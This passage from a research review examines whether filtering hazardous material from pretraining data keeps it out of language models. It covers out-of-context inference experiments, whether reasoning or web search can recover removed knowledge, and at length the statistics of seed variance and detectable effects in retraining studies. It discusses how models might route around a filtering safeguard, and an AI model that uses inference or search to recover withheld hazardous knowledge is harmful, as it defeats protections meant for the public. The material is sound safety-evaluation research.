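The coin task shows how much evidence a model can combine. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell, with 90 percent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. The models rarely stated the bias correctly, but in 22 of 24 cases the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on from the probabilities it gave to the two answers.

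GPT-3.5 could also use what it had worked out. When it was asked about typical food in the hidden city, it gave the correct option a probability of 57 percent, even though the other options were foods from neighbouring countries. It was much worse at combining two hidden functions, and beat the comparison score by only 6 percent on questions that applied one function to the output of another.

#### How far this applies to a filtered corpus

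The hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, all among the most famous in the world. The model's average error on distances to faraway cities was 283 kilometres, more than the distance from Paris to Brussels. A model with only a rough idea of the location might therefore name Paris because it is the best-known city in the area. The model could also pick the right city from a list of others in the same country, but the city's fame could help there too. A version of the test with small towns would show how precisely models can locate a place from such clues.

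In every task, the hidden fact connected a new label with something the model had already learned. GPT-3.5's earlier training had covered where Paris is and what people eat in France, so the model only had to learn that "City 50337" was another name for Paris. Working out a withheld scientific result might require a concept the model has not learned.

The evidence was also unusually concentrated. Each city had 5,045 training examples, all of the same type and with the same label. In a web corpus, the clues to a withheld fact might be a few dozen sentences in different styles, separated by billions of tokens of unrelated text. *Connecting the Dots* acknowledges that this could make inference harder, but adds that the greater variety of pretraining text might help. It concludes that the models it tested were unlikely to show this ability in situations that matter for safety, which would require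 much more complex inferences.

That conclusion is about models now several generations old. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, so more recent models may well be better. But the two models may differ in design and training as well as size, so the comparison is no basis for estimating how fast the ability grows.

The function task supports the distinction between arbitrary and derivable facts. Models trained only on statements of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. Yet GPT-3.5, trained only to give a function's output from its input, could also give the input from the output. *Connecting the Dots* suggests that this worked because the model could already invert simple functions, whereas nothing it had learned would let it reverse an arbitrary link between two unfamiliar names.

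### Models that can reason and search

Current models can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and many can search the web. Written reasoning removes one of the obstacles in *Connecting the Dots*, because a model that knows two facts can write down both and draw the conclusion, even if it did not connect them during training.

This leads to a serious objection to filtering as a safeguard. People worked out today's hazardous knowledge from more basic science, so a capable enough model that knows that science could do the same. Removing the basic science as well would make the model much less useful to doctors and researchers. A model with web search may not need to work anything out, because it can look up the removed documents. A developer would then need another safeguard, such as a monitor that stops the model from helping with dangerous requests. If that safeguard works,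 it should also stop the model from using hazardous knowledge it learned in training, so filtering would add little.

Anthropic's experiment gives this objection some support, because the model trained on filtered data kept about two thirds of the baseline's accuracy above chance. The model may have answered many of the questions from general science, but the same result could come from documents the filter missed or from questions that can be guessed.

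Filtering can still work when an answer could be inferred from the remaining text, because a model may not manage to infer it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored near chance on the cloze test of hazardous biology, although they had been trained on plenty of general biology. Those models were small, but the experiments with several model sizes found that the gap in loss between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. If larger models were increasingly able to fill in what the filter removed, we might expect the gap to narrow. Loss is a blunt measure of this ability, though, because most of the text in a technical document is detail that nobody could infer.

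Whether another safeguard makes filtering unnecessary also depends on who runs the model. A company that hosts its own model can monitor searches and written reasoning, and can refuse a request partway through. These controls don't apply to someone who has downloaded the parameters, so filtering is more useful for an open model. But users can still connect an open model to a search engine, and filtering then helps only with material that is hard to find or understand. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use a relevant passage in the prompt almost as well as the baseline could.

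The loss of useful science is easier to deal with when the developer hosts the model. The developer could offer most users a model trained without the hazardous subject, and train a second version further on the withheld text for scientists who register and pass a check. Most people would lose little, since few need such specialist knowledge. The second version would still need all the other safeguards, and the developer would have to keep its parameters from being stolen.

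The objection is more convincing for a hosted model with web access and a subject that is well covered online. The case for filtering is stronger when the developer releases the parameters and the important details are arbitrary, scarce or the result of long laboratory work, because neither reasoning nor a quick search would easily supply them. Researchers could give a filtered model and its baseline the same search tools and reasoning time, then measure how much of the gap between them remains. Searching would be harder for the filtered model than using a relevant passage supplied to it, because a model that has rarely encountered a subject's technical terms may not produce useful search queries.

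## Random variation between training runs and the size of detectable effects

A retrained model can score below its baseline even if the missing documents made no difference. One cause is the choice of test questions, since different questions about similar facts would have produced somewhat different scores. The other is the random seed, a number that determines a run's starting parameters and the order of its data. The variation in scores between runs that differ only in their seeds is called seed variance. Most of the drops described so far come from one model per corpus, so seed variance could account for part of them.

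### How the two errors combine

Suppose researchers train R models on the full corpus and R on the filtered one, and give them all the same Q questions. The variance (the squared standard deviation) of the difference between the two average scores is roughly:

*variance of the difference ≈ 2s² ÷ R + v ÷ Q*

Here s is the standard deviation between runs in underlying accuracy, which is the accuracy each run would have on an unlimited supply of similar questions, and v describes how much the gap between two models varies from question to question. Adding questions shrinks only the v term, so shrinking the s term requires more runs.

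The value of v depends on whether the analysis is paired. An unpaired analysis compares only the two models' total scores. At accuracy p, this gives v = 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 when p is 50 percent. A paired analysis compares the models question by question, and v is then close to the share of questions that exactly one model gets right. This share is usually well below 0.5, because questions that are easy for one model tend to be easy for the other.

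Kandpal and colleagues had 100 questions in each band of document frequency. Near 50 percent accuracy, an unpaired difference between two models has a standard error of √(0.5 ÷ 100), or about 7 points. Researchers often aim for 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of reporting one when none exists. The real difference must then be 2.8 standard errors, or about 20 points here. If the two models disagree on 20 of the 100 questions, comparing them question by question lowers the standard error to about 4.5 points and the detectable difference to about 12.5.

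These figures leave out seed variance. The table includes it, assuming for illustration that s is 2 points, and shows the smallest drop a paired analysis could detect with 80 percent power if the models disagree on 20 percent of questions.

| Questions | 1 run per corpus | 4 runs per corpus | 10 runs per corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.8 points | 13.1 | 12.8 |
| 1,000 | 8.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
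| Unlimited | 7.9 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

Extra training runs hardly reduce the smallest detectable drop when the test has only 100 questions. With 1,000 or more questions, having a single run per corpus becomes the main limit, and adding questions can't bring the smallest detectable drop below 7.9 points.

The table also assumes that researchers know s. One run per corpus gives no estimate of it, and three runs give a very poor one. The 95 percent interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it.

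In the Wikipedia experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues, the retrained model lost 261 facts and gained about 160, so the two models disagreed on 13 percent of the test. The net loss of about 100 facts is nearly five standard errors in a paired test, so these two models almost certainly differ on facts of this kind. A paired test can't show whether another pair of runs would differ too. If s, the standard deviation between training runs, were above about 1 point, the 3-point drop would no longer be significant.

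### Measured differences between runs

The most useful measurements for factual questions come from *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024). They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens, changing only the starting parameters. In the table, the spread between runs is a standard deviation averaged over checkpoints. The last column is the standard error from the limited number of questions, which I calculated from their published margins.

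| Test | Questions | Mean accuracy | Spread between runs | Error from questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 42.7% | 0.45 points | 0.42 points |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 16.4% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| MMLU, cloze | 14,042 | 37.5% | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| COPA | 100 | 78.8% | 2.15 | 4.2 |

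On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which require the model to write a factual answer from memory, the spread between runs is slightly larger than the error from the limited number of questions. On HellaSwag and the cloze version of MMLU, the spread is about half that error. Madaan and colleagues write that seed variance is generally well below the 95 percent interval, but they are comparing one standard deviation with a margin of almost two standard errors.

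A spread of 0.45 points is much smaller than the 2 points assumed above. If the spread were this small in a retraining experiment, a drop of 1.8 points could be detected with one run per corpus and unlimited questions. However, the 0.45 figure is the spread of an average over thousands of questions in fairly large models, and all ten runs used the same data order.

Results on smaller models are less reassuring. In a later part of Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* series, 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens with eight random seeds differed greatly in benchmark accuracy. The differences were still substantial when the data order was fixed and only the starting parameters varied. HellaSwag was again one of the more stable tests.

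#### Stable averages and unstable answers

Training runs can have similar average accuracy and still differ on many individual answers. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, in *PolyPythias*. Accuracy was generally consistent between seeds. They also measured agreement on individual answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On a four-option test where models choose each option equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to about 62 percent of questions.

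The facts that one retrained model lost are weak evidence of which facts depended on the removed documents, because many of those answers might have changed even if no documents had been removed. This applies to small models answering school science questions, since PolyPythias has no fact-recall test such as TriviaQA.

A whole run occasionally goes wrong. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. If a fifth of runs failed like this, more than a third of two-model comparisons would include at least one failure. Researchers should check the training loss to spot such runs, and apply the same rule for discarding them to both corpora.

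Newer work on larger models also found that averages are steadier than narrow tests. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) examines whether a model benefits from training on artificial sequences before it trains on text. With three seeds at 3 billion parameters, it reports baseline averages of 54.0 to 54.5 and gains of 1.7 to 1.9 points. On a grammar test, the estimated effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so a researcher who ran only one seed could have drawn the wrong conclusion about grammar.

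Fine-tuning also adds random variation, which matters for relearning tests and for the attribution experiments that started from a pretrained model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, roughly twice the error from sampling questions. The paper estimates that detecting an effect of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs per recipe, and detecting 3.2 points would take about 40. These numbers are very rough because the standard deviation comes from only three runs.

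#### Rare facts

Recall of rare facts can vary far more between runs than average scores do. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, trained small models on invented biographies, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times. They compared ordinary training with training in less precise, 4-bit arithmetic, using six seeds for their main comparisons. Among facts that appeared eight times, recall ranged from 58 to 84 percent between seeds with one number format, but only from 77 to 78 percent with the other. A range of 26 points over six runs suggests a standard deviation of roughly 10 points.

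The variation between runs probably depends on more than a fact's rarity. Recall rises steeply once a model has seen a fact a moderate number of times, so a run that learns slightly less efficiently gets many more facts in that range wrong. Its accuracy changes little on facts that appear hundreds of times, which it still learns, or on facts that appear once, which it wouldn't have learned anyway. In Kandpal and colleagues' experiment, accuracy should therefore vary most in the middle frequency bands. Both models mostly got the rarest facts wrong, so their accuracy on those facts could differ only slightly.

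Average loss is a poor guide to these differences. Lu and Zhang divided the people in their data equally among nine levels of exposure, each twice the one before. The two groups with the most exposure supply three quarters of the tokens that state facts, so they dominate the average. On the biographies, 4-bit training required 1.32 times as many exposures to reach the same recall (95 percent interval 1.16 to 1.50), but the loss differed by less than 1 percent. A random-removal control could therefore have the same loss as the baseline and still have learned fewer rare facts.

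These models had about 29 million parameters and were trained on artificial text. Neither Madaan and colleagues nor van der Wal and colleagues give separate figures for rare and common facts, so the size of the difference in a large model trained on web text is unknown.

### Error bars in the main studies

The researchers who repeated their pretraining mostly did so with small models.

| Study | Largest filtered model | Pretraining runs per corpus |
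|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | 4.8 billion parameters | 1 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | "medium" | not stated |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | 1, with no repeats mentioned |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | 1 |
| Oji and colleagues | 572 million | 1 |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | 3 below 2 billion parameters, 1 above |
| Misra and Mahowald | 97 million | 3 |
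| Patil and colleagues | 68 million | 5 |
| Dai and colleagues | 67 million | 5 |

Some of these studies repeated later stages of their work. O'Brien and colleagues ran their relearning test four times per model, and Rathi and Radford used three seeds when they trained models to refuse medical questions. These repeats measure random variation in the further training but not in pretraining, because they all start from the same pretrained models.

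#### Similar models as substitutes for repeats

O'Brien and colleagues' four filtered models had cloze scores of 24.4, 25.2, 25.7 and 26.8 percent. Their standard deviation, about 1 point, gives a rough idea of the seed variance. It should tend to overstate the noise because it includes any real differences between the filters, although four models are too few to measure the noise precisely. The baseline scored 36.3 percent, almost 11 points above the filtered models' average. Even allowing for the small number of models, a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. On the multiple-choice subset, the gap is 7.6 points and the standard deviation is 1.1, which is also convincing.

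The calculation assumes that baseline runs vary about as much as filtered ones. Baseline runs could vary more, because they learn more of the material and so have more facts in the range where recall is unstable.

The Persian experiment has less room for error. When Oji and colleagues deleted every sentence naming the subject, accuracy on 500 facts fell by 14.2 points, a large drop even if s is 2 points. Deleting only the sentences with both names lowered it by 6.6 points. If the models disagreed on 20 percent of facts, this smaller drop is 3.3 standard errors without seed variance, but 1.9 if s is 2 points. The finding that much knowledge survives this deletion doesn't depend on whether the drop is significant, but the exact share that survives depends on the size of the drop.

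#### Anthropic's ±0.4

Chen and colleagues give their two scores as 33.7 and 30.8 percent, each ±0.4, without explaining the margin. It could describe variation between repeated tests of the same model, perhaps with different examples in the prompt, or between repeated training runs. It is probably not the usual error from sampling questions. At that accuracy, a standard error of 0.4 points would require about 14,000 questions, and a 95 percent margin of 0.4 points over 50,000. The 1,273 questions of WMDP-Bio would give a standard error of 1.3 points.

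If it is the standard deviation between training runs, the 2.9-point drop is about five times the noise expected in a difference between two runs. If it measures something else, the variation between seeds has to be estimated from other models. Madaan and colleagues found a spread of 0.8 points between seeds on ARC-Challenge, a science test with 1,165 questions. With that spread, the drop would be about 2.6 times the expected noise.

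That would be enough for one planned comparison, but Chen and colleagues chose their threshold after trying several. If they tried five, a standard correction for multiple comparisons would also require about 2.6, so the result would be borderline. O'Brien and colleagues' larger drop makes a real effect more believable, but the Anthropic scores alone are much weaker evidence than a reader might assume from the ±0.4.

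### Showing that nothing changed

A filter should also leave other abilities intact, and researchers often support the claim that it does by reporting no significant drop. This is weak evidence when the test is small or noisy, because a real drop might also fail to reach significance. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that any change is small. Researchers choose a margin they consider too small to matter, then test whether the change is reliably above the negative margin and below the positive one. They can claim equivalence only if both tests succeed.

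Maiwald and colleagues did this for their protein models. Using two one-sided tests on 3,000 sequences, they found that the change in loss on non-viral proteins was within ±0.02. That margin is an eighth of the increase in loss on viral proteins that their broadest filter caused in the 650-million-parameter model.

The test accounts for random variation in the choice of sequences, but not between training runs. It shows that these particular models perform almost identically, and testing on more sequences can't show whether models trained with other seeds would too. But the change stayed within 0.008 at every model size, so large seed variance in this loss is unlikely.

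Maiwald and colleagues tested whether a model's internal signals reveal which distant parts of a folded protein touch. Removing viral proteins from the training data improved these predictions for non-viral proteins by 0.73 percentage points at 650 million parameters and 0.60 at 3 billion, with p-values below 10⁻⁷. Those p-values reflect variation between proteins. Because they trained each model with only one seed, the p-values can't distinguish a benefit of filtering from random variation between training runs. They acknowledge that using one seed reduces their confidence in differences between model sizes. The consistency of their trend in loss gives it some support, because if size had no effect, the results for five sizes would be in increasing order by chance only once in 120 times.

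An equivalence test can also be applied to the control in the Persian experiment, where deleting random sentences raised accuracy by 0.6 points. If the two models disagreed on 20 percent of the 500 facts, the 90 percent interval would run from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 3.9, without accounting for seed variance. The control would then pass an equivalence test with a margin of 4 points but fail one with a margin of 2.

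### Reducing the noise at a reasonable cost

#### More runs with smaller models

If training text grows in proportion to model size, a model a tenth as large takes about a hundredth of the compute. Researchers could train dozens of small pairs with less compute than one large pair needs. This works only for facts that the small models can learn, and small runs may not vary as much as large ones do. In PolyPythias, both failed runs were at the largest size, so testing only the four smaller sizes would have missed them.

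For a larger model, a check that needs less compute is to repeat only the end of training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) did this with a 1.6-billion-parameter model, running the last tenth of training on three separate sets of data. The average score had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, although one commonsense test ranged from 63.1 to 64.8 percent. Because the three versions share the first 90 percent of training, these figures give a minimum for seed variance and could greatly underestimate it.

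#### More facts and finer scores

Testing more facts in the same run takes little extra compute, and moving from 100 to 1,000 questions lowers the smallest detectable drop in the first table from 14.8 to 8.9 points. But each extra target fact requires more deletions, which make the filtered corpus less like the original. Untargeted facts can be added without further deletions, and they show whether the retrained model is weaker in general.

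Madaan and colleagues recommend scoring the probability a model gives to an answer instead of counting right and wrong answers, which they found gives a much higher ratio of average score to spread between runs. For retraining, though, what matters is how far the score is above that of a model without the knowledge. If such a model would give each of four options a probability of 25 percent, subtracting that baseline reduces the advantage of probability scoring on ARC-Challenge from about eightfold to 1.5-fold, and ordinary accuracy does better on the cloze version of MMLU. Probabilities can still be useful for facts whose answers rarely change from wrong to right, but the improvement needs checking for each test.

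#### Shared starting points and data order

Giving both models in a pair the same starting parameters and data order costs no extra compute. If their scores then have a correlation of r, the run term in the formula becomes:

*2s² × (1 − r) ÷ R*

Pairing runs by seed halves the variance from training if the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5. Lu and Zhang pair their runs this way. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* hints that such correlations exist, since its gains varied less between seeds than its baseline scores did, but three seeds are too few to be sure.

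Removing a document makes pairing harder because all the later text moves forward, and the two models no longer train on the same batches. Researchers can avoid this by filling each gap with unrelated text of the same length, but they would still need several pairs with different seeds. A shared data order alone also leaves some variance, since results varied among the ten models in Madaan and colleagues' study, which differed only in their starting parameters.

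#### Random assignment of facts

The most efficient design for separate facts is to choose at random which ones to remove. With 2,000 target facts, for example, researchers can train one model without the documents for a random half and another without the documents for the other half. Each model serves as the baseline for the facts removed from the other, so every fact has one score with its documents and one without.

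This cancels any general difference between the two runs. If one model is 3 points better overall, it adds 3 points to the estimated effect for the facts it kept and subtracts 3 points for the facts it lost, so averaging over the two halves leaves the effect of removal. With 20 percent disagreement and s at 2 points, this design could detect a drop as small as 2.8 points. Comparing an ordinary baseline with one retrained model also requires two training runs, but with the same 2,000 facts the smallest drop it could detect is 8.4 points.

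Researchers have used parts of this approach before. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned how often their inserted texts appeared, and measurements of counterfactual memorization relied on random subsets of documents. Randomly assigning real facts takes some care because a page about Dante may support several target facts. Assigning whole subjects instead of individual facts would keep most shared pages in one group. Chance differences that affect only certain facts would remain, so the experiment would still need many subjects.

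The design doesn't suit a whole field such as hazardous biology, because the documents kept for one half of the facts would help a model answer questions about the other half. Repeated runs are harder to avoid there, but they don't have to be divided evenly between filtered and baseline models. O'Brien and colleagues compared four filtered models with a single baseline. If all the models vary equally, adding a second baseline would reduce the standard error of the average filtering effect by 23 percent, while adding a fifth filtered model would cost as much and reduce it by 2 percent.
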